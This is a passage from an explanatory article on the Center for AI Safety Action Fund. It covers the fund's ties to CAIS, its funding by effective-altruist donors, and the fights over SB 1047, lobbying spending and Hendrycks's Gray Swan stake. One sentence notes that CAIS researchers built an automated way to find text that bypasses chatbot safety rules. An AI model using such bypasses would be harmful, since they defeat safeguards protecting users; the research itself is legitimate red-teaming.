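# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the charge of "doomer" lobbying paid for by effective altruists

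## The Action Fund, its backers and the bill that made it a target

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that lobbies the US government and state legislatures for laws to guard against large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). It is the political counterpart of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and education charity in the same city. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, heads both. The Action Fund became widely known in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the companies building the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. By then, journalists, investors and technology companies had begun to describe the Action Fund as part of a network funded by a few very rich donors, and people still describe it that way.

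### CAIS and the extinction statement

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Much of its work is ordinary for a research institute. Its researchers have published a long survey of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including engineered pandemics and autonomous warfare. With colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, they also developed an automated way to find text that bypasses chatbots' safety rules. CAIS has also provided computing power to outside safety researchers, taught an online course and paid for a fellowship for philosophers.

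The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) became famous for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no argument, probability or policy, which presumably made it easier for people with very different views on regulation to sign. Critics later used the list of signers against CAIS, because it included the heads of companies that any AI safety law would have to cover.

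Legislators have continued to use CAIS's work. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the statement as a sign of how seriously experts take the loss of human control over AI. It also quoted a passage by Hendrycks on what persuasive AI systems could do to public debate.

### Why a charity sets up a second organization

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in exchange the law restricts the charity's political activity. It may not back or oppose candidates. It may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of its activities. A charity can replace that vague test with a limit on its lobbying spending, which rises with its budget to a maximum of $1 million a year.

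Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organizations, which also pay no income tax, but their donors can't deduct their gifts. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists the Action Fund as ineligible for deductible contributions. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and can do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. Many groups pair the two forms, including the Sierra Club and the American Civil Liberties Union.

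A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors' names from the public. The copy of the Action Fund's 2024 tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, has the word "restricted" in place of contributors' names and amounts. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, treats secrecy as a fairly minor matter for groups that run events or polls, but objects much more to it in groups that pass money to super PACs, the election-spending committees that must otherwise disclose who funds them. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity and no grants to other organizations for 2024.

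The Action Fund dates from July 2023, two months after the extinction statement. On its first tax return, excerpted in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, it said it was still seeking 501(c)(4) status and money. It hired an executive director, Varun Krovi, that September, and its federal lobbying registration took effect on September 11. Although the registration is in the Action Fund's name, press reports tended to treat the Action Fund and CAIS as one organization. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that CAIS had registered its first federal lobbyist, and *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Bordelon's early 2024 article for Politico, also named CAIS.

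The Action Fund is legally separate from CAIS and has its own accounts and paid staff, who numbered two in 2023 and four in 2024. Its income grew from about $0.7 million to $3.6 million over the same period. Hendrycks is its unpaid president and spends five hours a week in the role. On the 2024 return that Siviq reproduces, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other entity. But on the same return it gave CAIS's web address as its own and reported that its accounts were included in a consolidated audit, which covers more than one organization. It is not unreasonable to treat the two as a single enterprise under Hendrycks, though their legal separation still matters for questions about who paid for what.

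### From state safety law to chips

The Action Fund spent much of 2024 on SB 1047 and has since focused mostly on federal policy and the specialized chips used to train AI models. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan, drawing on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The recommendations covered nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands), deterrence and competitiveness.

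Three of the six statements the Action Fund lists from March 2025 to March 2026 concern the Chip Security Act, a federal bill that would require a way to verify where AI chips are. When the Action Fund endorsed the bill in March 2026, it cited an estimate that smugglers had diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. It also thanked three Republican and two Democratic members of Congress for their work on the bill.

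The standing list in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* is broader:

- federal money for American chip factories, with faster permits and easier immigration for skilled workers
- stricter enforcement of export controls, and a registry of the most advanced chips
- "geofencing", hardware that would make a chip unusable in a country not authorized to have it
- protection for whistleblowers, and a duty on providers of advanced models to know who their customers are
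- American leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test AI models

Chip makers would welcome some of this and resist the rest. Geofencing in particular goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which the Action Fund recommended partly on the grounds that it needs no "kill switches".

The Action Fund's vocabulary has changed along with its targets. Its stated purpose on its 2023 and 2024 tax returns was to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. Its website now lists American leadership in AI as its first priority and national security threats as its second, and the list doesn't include the word "extinction". The change may reflect a new audience more than new beliefs, since Hendrycks still runs the organization.

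### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism comes up in nearly every account of who pays for work of this kind. Its followers try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or effort, using evidence and calculation to decide how. The movement took shape in the 2010s, and Matsakis places its beginnings at Oxford University and in Silicon Valley. Its early causes were global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Part of the movement later gave priority to the long-term future, reasoning that extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small cut in its probability could be worth more than almost anything else a donor can buy. People who accept this, and who think advanced AI might cause extinction, will put a lot of money into AI safety, though many effective altruists give to other things.

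The movement's name became a liability in late 2022, when police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of its largest donors, on fraud charges. Some people in AI policy who were once involved in the movement have since kept their distance from it. Matsakis cites Daniel Colson, the founder of the AI Policy Institute in Washington, who once helped direct a project to start effective altruist clubs at every college.

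Open Philanthropy is the largest grantmaker associated with effective altruism. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much good more money would do. They then recommend grants, and Good Ventures has funded most of them, so records of the couple's giving often carry the foundation's name. Cause IQ, for instance, lists a $5.16 million grant from Good Ventures to CAIS.

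On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it wanted to advise more donors than its founding couple, Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024. Tuna and Moskovitz have given more than $4 billion through the organization, according to the same announcement, to causes that include malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and the treatment of farm animals. Its work on AI safety started in 2015 and had received more than $330 million by October 2023, according to Matsakis's figures. AI is therefore a minority of what the organization funds, but the amount is large for a field as small as AI safety. Most of the criticism predates the name change and refers to Open Philanthropy.

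### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) on February 7, 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organizations that back it and often help write it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Action Fund; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, praised the bill's "clear, predictable, common sense legal standards" in a press release quoted by InfluenceWatch, a conservative directory of advocacy groups.

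The bill applied to a model only if training it cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both thresholds were meant for models beyond any then known to exist. The law would also have covered a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for its own purposes). Companies could be based anywhere, provided they did business in California.

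The harms in view were very large ones. The bill listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes an AI system commits on its own, where these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and anything else of similar gravity. A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down.
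2. Before release, it had to assess the risks, take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm and submit a statement of compliance.
3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year.

The bill would have protected employees who reported safety problems. It also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the state's role, and for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

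Wiener softened the bill on August 15 after advice from industry, dropping a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges. The bill's standard also weakened over time, from "reasonable assurance" against harm to "reasonable care". Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day.

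Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting to its design rather than its sponsors. He said it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did comparable damage.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a successor bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserved the main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Late amendments removed the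 independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Two of the earlier bill's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. The committee's September 11 analysis lists several dozen registered supporters, including AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, but not the Action Fund or CAIS. Their absence is not evidence that they opposed the bill. The Action Fund's published statements from those months are about chips.

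The criticism began before SB 1047. Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, but a bill with the Action Fund's name on it gave opponents something specific to attack. They make three charges. The first is that billionaires close to effective altruism fund the Action Fund and its allies, which gives a small ideological circle too much influence over AI policy. The second is regulatory capture. Opponents say the rules these groups lobby for would serve private interests, either by burdening startups and open-source developers to the advantage of the largest AI companies, or by creating a market for safety businesses such as one Hendrycks helped to found. The third is that the Action Fund's people are "doomers", or alarmists about human extinction, and that the movement behind them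 is astroturf, a campaign its funders have made to look like public concern.

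## The funding charge: Politico's reporting on AI safety money

The funding charge developed in a series of articles by Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon. The articles cover two kinds of spending that are easy to confuse: a large philanthropic program that places AI specialists in congressional offices and think tanks, and registered lobbying, on which safety groups spent far less. The Action Fund is a lobbying group, but the largest sums Bordelon reported were for the philanthropic program.

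### Fellows in Congress

Bordelon's October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in government. He reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in federal departments and at think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded directly. It gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 and had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and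 Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants by 2021.

The article briefly mentions CAIS as the organizer of the extinction statement and the recipient of a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. It doesn't mention the Action Fund, which was then three months old.

A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries in this way, so the ethics specialists Bordelon interviewed objected to the funder's interests rather than to the practice itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, and called the Horizon program a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought funding fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from.

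They mostly meant interests in OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and the next year Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. By the time of the article, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

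Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called it "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that the program officer had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. This is a decent answer to the suspicion of personal enrichment, but a milder conflict remains because a more valuable Anthropic would mean more money for the causes Moskovitz supports.

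Levine also said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

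Days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That goes too far, because Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, where Bordelon found some of them. But an outsider would have had trouble working out how much of the money behind them came from Open Philanthropy.

### Registered lobbyists, and the industry's answer

In early 2024 Bordelon reported that CAIS and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an unrelated group in Washington, had each spent close to $100,000 on direct lobbying in the last three months of 2023. CAIS's registered lobbying organization was the Action Fund, which spent $139,139 in total that year, according to Cause IQ. If both figures are right, lobbying took up most of the Action Fund's first budget, and most of the lobbying money must have gone to staff pay, because all other expenses came to about $32,500.

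CAIP made the severe demands that Bordelon reported: permits for "high-risk" AI systems, liability for serious harm, and a power for regulators to pause projects in an emergency. The Action Fund's entry in ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, a listing of federal registrations, mentions only "monitoring" proposals in Congress and the US AI Safety Institute. Lobbyists often describe their work in bland terms, so the entry isn't good evidence of what the Action Fund's lobbyists asked for in meetings.

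Bordelon wrote that "the groups" drew money from organizations close to the AI industry, such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. That wording doesn't show which organizations funded which groups. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, replied that the risks of AI "remain neglected" and that development could outpace work on those risks. He gave a reason for lobbying but did not address who funds it.

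By the spring, the companies had the advantage over the safety groups. Politico reported that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were part of a campaign that had spent tens of millions of dollars opposing strict safety rules. IBM's chief lobbyist said his side had outmaneuvered the safety groups, which had fewer connections in Washington. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent before supporting one. CAIS summarized the article in its *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, disclosing at the end of the summary that the Action Fund also lobbies and noting that its filings are public.

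Politico's coverage from Sacramento also describes effective lobbying by industry. *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) reports that large companies and venture capital groups got the third-party audits removed from SB 53 and the revenue threshold raised.

### Following the money

Bordelon showed that a few donors fund many AI safety groups. Public records only partly settle the narrower question of whether their money paid for the Action Fund's lobbying.

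The link from Moskovitz and Tuna to CAIS is well documented. Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant is almost certainly the same money as the $5.16 million that Cause IQ lists under Good Ventures. But Open Philanthropy gave it to CAIS, a charity, more than half a year before the Action Fund existed. CAIS has since found other supporters. It took in $10.2 million in 2024, and no single funder supplied half or more of its revenue, according to Impala's nonprofit database profile, *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Two of the major funders in the profile, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, manage donor-advised funds. These accounts let individuals direct gifts while the fund's sponsor appears as the giver, so even some of CAIS's donors are hard to identify.

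The link from CAIS to the Action Fund is much weaker. A charity can give money to a lobbying group, but the gift generally counts as lobbying by the charity unless the charity restricts it to other work. The Action Fund received $3.53 million in contributions in 2024, according to its return on Siviq, all from donors whose names are secret. It also reported $98,798 in donated services or facilities. CAIS is the obvious candidate for that donation because the two groups share a president and web address, but the return doesn't identify the donor.

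Tallinn, not Moskovitz, is the donor with the clearest link to the Action Fund. He gives partly through a process in which outside evaluators recommend how to divide his money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports twelve evaluators in 2025, three of them anonymous. Their recommendations that year included $772,000 for the Action Fund and a separate $289,000 for CAIS, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2026).

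Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* (2026) lists an earlier gift of $1 million from Tallinn to the Action Fund in 2024, but the evidence attached to the entry lists the charity, Center for AI Safety, Inc., as the recipient. If the Action Fund did receive this money, it made up a little over a quarter of the fund's contributions that year.

None of these records shows a grant from Open Philanthropy to the Action Fund, but they don't rule one out, because the donors' names are withheld. Open Philanthropy funds the charity, CAIS, but the claim that it pays for the Action Fund's lobbyists is an inference.

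The Action Fund spent $2.39 million in 2024, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists, $476,914 on lawyers, $765,098 on other contractors and about $570,000 on its own staff. The lobbying figure covers both Washington and Sacramento, where SB 1047 was before the legislature. The Action Fund also reported that it paid no contractor more than $100,000. If so, at least six lobbyists or firms must have shared the lobbying fees. That would be a lot for an organization with four employees, so the contractor entry may be a mistake.

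A commenter on an effective altruist forum wrote that in 2024 several lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Action Fund, and added that this was not meant to suggest a conflict of interest. The claim is difficult to check because the comment doesn't name the firm and the return doesn't name the lobbyists. One candidate is Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm that began working for OpenAI on November 21, 2023. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists four lobbyists, including Reginald Babin, Schumer's former chief counsel. Another candidate is DLA Piper, which started lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023, according to Bloomberg Law.

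Lobbying firms must register separately for each client, so proving the claim would require a second filing that names the Action Fund as the client and some of the same people as lobbyists. The Action Fund's entry in ProPublica's list is for in-house lobbying, so it doesn't provide that proof. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and it would show little even if true, since lobbying firms routinely work for many clients.

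### What critics think the money buys

Some of the critics in Bordelon's reporting think the money helps large AI companies by keeping smaller competitors out. Others think it distracts lawmakers from harms that AI already causes.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said a focus on extinction would push aside the problems of bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction". His argument depends on Congress having little time for technology. If lawmakers will pass only one AI law before they move on, whoever decides what they worry about first has considerable influence over that law.

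The best evidence for this view comes from Lieu, whom Politico interviewed for an article about effective altruists in Washington. The article dates from around the end of 2023 and was reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Lieu believed the people who warned him about existential threats were sincere, but said very few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias. In the same article, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to focus on global catastrophes to win Open Philanthropy grants. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before the first grant, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks.

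Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that concern about catastrophes meant dismissing other research. He pointed out that before COVID, people had called the group's pandemic work speculative. Levine said that many of the group's AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. A RAND spokesperson said analysts could and should study both kinds of risk at once. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress.

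The complaint is fair as a description of the Action Fund. Neither SB 1047 nor the Action Fund's list of priorities addresses biased algorithms or lost jobs. It is much harder to show that rules on those subjects would have passed if the safety groups had not lobbied. Public Citizen, a consumer group, helped organize a briefing in September 2023 to draw Congress's attention to AI's effects on civil rights, so it had good reason to resent a distraction. Yet the group wrote in *Generative Influence*, its later study of AI lobbying, that a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists had "effectively throttled" federal regulation. If that is right, companies did more than the safety groups to block the rules Raji wanted.

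### How much the industry spends

Safety groups usually answer the funding charge by saying that companies spend far more. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a rebuttal to Bordelon's article on the lobbyists, claimed that companies spend at least 200 times as much and accused Politico of looking only at the side with less money. The figure is worth checking, but the accusation looks unfair, because Bordelon also reported on the industry's campaign that spring.

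The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to OpenSecrets figures in the CAIS newsletter. In 2024, when the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists about half a million dollars for state and federal work combined, Politico put the industry campaign in the tens of millions.

AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The Action Fund's entire 2024 budget equals less than 2 percent of that amount. Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.02 million on lobbying, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that tracks corporate influence on government. That is about twice what the Action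 Fund paid outside lobbyists in all of 2024. Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbying firms in the same quarter, according to the website of Mehlman Consulting, a Washington lobbying firm.

A ratio of 200 to one still looks too high for the safety side as a whole, at least by 2025. Against a total of $130 million, it would leave about $650,000 for all the safety groups in the country combined. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has an AI lobbying team with $2.81 million in spending behind it, though the site places the group midway between industry and the safety advocates. The $130 million is also an imperfect measure of opposition to safety rules, because it presumably includes lobbying over contracts and data centers, and because some companies have supported safety bills, as Anthropic did with SB 53. But Time reported that OpenAI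 and Anthropic tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings, whatever they said in public.

The reply holds up well for lobbying, especially for the Action Fund. It does less to answer Bordelon's first article, because grants to think tanks and salaries for congressional fellows don't count as lobbying and so don't appear in these totals. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, was talking about AI policy fellows and staff when he told Politico that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favor. Companies could outspend the safety groups many times over on lobbyists while Open Philanthropy paid for a large share of the experts lawmakers consulted.

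### The 2026 elections

Safety advocates became large political spenders in 2026, through groups other than the Action Fund. The main one is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stronger oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It has ties to three political action committees (PACs), one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. On the other side, Leading the Future, an industry-friendly super PAC, claimed $125 million in February, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Sludge, 2026). The two groups were fairly evenly matched, though Meta was also funding its own super PACs.

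Calling this a contest between the industry and its critics is also misleading, because $20 million of Public First Action's money came from Anthropic. Criticizing this from the left, Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, compared spending by Anthropic and similar companies to the pro-Israel lobby's and called it just as deceptive. The other $60 million of Public First Action's money again raises the question of disclosure. Transformer's complaint about secrecy was mainly about Public First Action because it was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) so far to pass money to super PACs. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) on the industry's side, also keeps its donors private, but it had not passed money to super PACs.

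Stretton's and Skaggs's objections to hidden interests apply more strongly to Public First Action than to Hendrycks's Action Fund. The Action Fund's 2024 tax return shows no election work, though the return doesn't cover the 2026 campaign. Public First Action's $80 million is also more than thirty times what the Action Fund spent in 2024, so counting the two together would greatly exaggerate the Action Fund's resources.

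## The regulatory capture charge: SB 1047 and Gray Swan

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts it. The Action Fund is not an industry, so its critics have to say who would profit from the rules it wants. They have given three answers, and each rests on its own premises:

- Large AI companies would profit. This requires that safety rules weigh more heavily on smaller rivals, and that the large companies or their friends shaped the rules with that in mind.
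- Safety auditors would profit. This requires that the law creates demand for a service, that someone behind the law sells it, and that the prospect of sales influenced the law.
- The people who wrote the law would gain posts and authority. This requires that the sponsors really wrote it, that it set up an office with power over companies, and that they or their allies could expect to fill it.

Influence alone isn't enough for any of these, because a lobby can get the law it wanted and that law can still be good for the public.

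### Large companies and their rivals

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued for the first answer in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, claiming that the "true purpose" of AI safety regulation was to hold back startups and open-source AI models, which anyone may download and modify. Small developers have less money to spend on compliance.

The part of the charge about startups is easy to check against SB 1047's thresholds. In its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) sets duties that begin at $100 million in computing power for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning a larger company's model. A startup that spent $5 million on either would have no duties under the bill, so it would not need a safety protocol or an auditor.

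SB 1047 covers a laboratory that spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before training, the laboratory must protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, put senior staff in charge of the safety protocol and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it must test for critical harms and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Every year it must hire an auditor and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It must report a safety incident within 72 hours. If a violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty can reach 10 percent of the computing cost, or $15 million in this case, and 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later violation.

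So an ordinary startup faced no direct cost, but the indirect costs are harder to dismiss. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies can count on the rules to take effect just when an open model becomes a competitive threat. A company moving from an $80 million model to a $120 million one would indeed take on all these duties at once, though few people would call that company a startup.

Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and a prominent critic of the bill, had a better argument. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that holding companies liable for what strangers do with their models would discourage them from releasing powerful models openly. A startup that builds on Meta's free models could lose them even if the law didn't apply to it.

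In Politico's October 2023 article, Deborah Raji objected that if companies needed a license to build advanced AI, only a few could meet the conditions, and the system would entrench the leading companies. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* makes much the same argument from the right, saying that Sam Altman can easily favor licensing when OpenAI is already an incumbent with billions behind it. Mike Levine's reply that Open Philanthropy was not after money doesn't answer this objection, because licensing could entrench OpenAI whether or not anyone at Open Philanthropy wanted it to.

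Raji's argument doesn't apply well to SB 1047, because the bill relied mainly on liability and didn't require a license. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, an August 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, concedes that licensing might help established companies but says no company wants more liability.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, according to a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who cited anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against the bill. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it.

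Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. Alexander wrote that it "ultimately came out in support". In August 2024, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that Anthropic had not formally supported the bill, though it thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Calvin worked on the bill and had good reason to claim an endorsement if there was one, so his version is probably right.

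Alexander thought the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". Their opposition does make it very unlikely that those three were behind the bill or expected to gain from it. It is also awkward for Andrew Ng, whom Obsolete lists among those who say the industry promotes talk of extinction to control regulation, because he and much of that industry opposed SB 1047. But a company can misjudge its interests and fight a rule that would have protected it, and Alexander's argument doesn't cover Anthropic or xAI.

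Both companies had ties to the bill's backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser. Hendrycks took a symbolic one-dollar salary and no equity from xAI, so he had no direct financial stake in its success. Alexander gives him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement, which would mean that he influenced the company rather than the reverse.

Anthropic did shape the bill, but its changes made it weaker. Obsolete reports that Anthropic asked for extensive changes and got most of them, including a limit on the state's power to seek penalties before a model had done any harm. It also tried to make auditors optional, but failed. These changes would have lightened the burden on every covered company, including Anthropic's competitors, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was using the bill to keep them out.

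### Gray Swan

The charge about auditors concerns Hendrycks personally. On July 2, 2024, he testified for SB 1047 before a California legislative committee. The version of the bill printed the next day required developers of covered models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. On July 16, Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety and security tools, launched publicly. Its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

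On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics publication, reported that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. He had helped with a bill that would create a market for compliance services, and he part-owned a company that might serve that market.

Hendrycks had already answered the suggestion online, writing that the bill's auditors would do the kind of check an accounting firm does ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") and would not judge whether a company's testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer these audits and that he, as an adviser, was not involved in any such work. Pirate Wires replied that an accounting firm would still need data from a testing tool such as Gray Swan's Shade, so the company could profit without auditing anyone.

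Each side was right about part of the text. The July version required auditors to assess the developer's steps to comply, its internal controls and any violations, which fits Hendrycks's description. But it also required developers to identify specific tests that would give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and they could have bought those tests from Gray Swan. Gray Swan would have had few such customers, since only companies with $100 million models would have had to comply.

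Pirate Wires also corrected its article, which had first said that the proposed state regulator could designate the auditors. The bill's June text had required something similar, that auditors be accredited by the regulator, but the July 3 amendments deleted the requirement.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become an auditing company, and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. In his own announcement, Hendrycks called the divestment a signal that he did this work on principle, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to divest too.

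The statement calls Hendrycks one of the company's advisers, while Pirate Wires and Ball call him a co-founder. Gray Swan's own website had used both titles, so "adviser" alone understates his role. For a conflict of interest, equity matters more than the title, and he had equity to give up. Alexander put it at about $20 million, which can only be a rough figure because Gray Swan was a private company that had just launched.

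The divestment ended the financial conflict, but only after a reporter had written about it. Gray Swan was still operating in secret when Hendrycks testified on July 2, so the public could not consider his stake when judging his testimony. That criticism is fair even if his motives were entirely good.

There is no evidence that the stake influenced the bill, and the history of the audit clause suggests it did not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, describes a bill in which the accreditation of outside auditors was "optional". The committee's amendments made outside audits mandatory. Hendrycks or the Action Fund may have privately encouraged this, but the analysis presents the change as the committee's own.

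### Who wrote the bill, and who would have enforced it

Ball's broader complaint was about power. He wrote that CAIS had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name", and that people who draft laws are often well placed to become gatekeepers once those laws take effect. He summed up most of the safety community's proposals as a demand to be put in charge of AI development because its members had worried about the subject for years.

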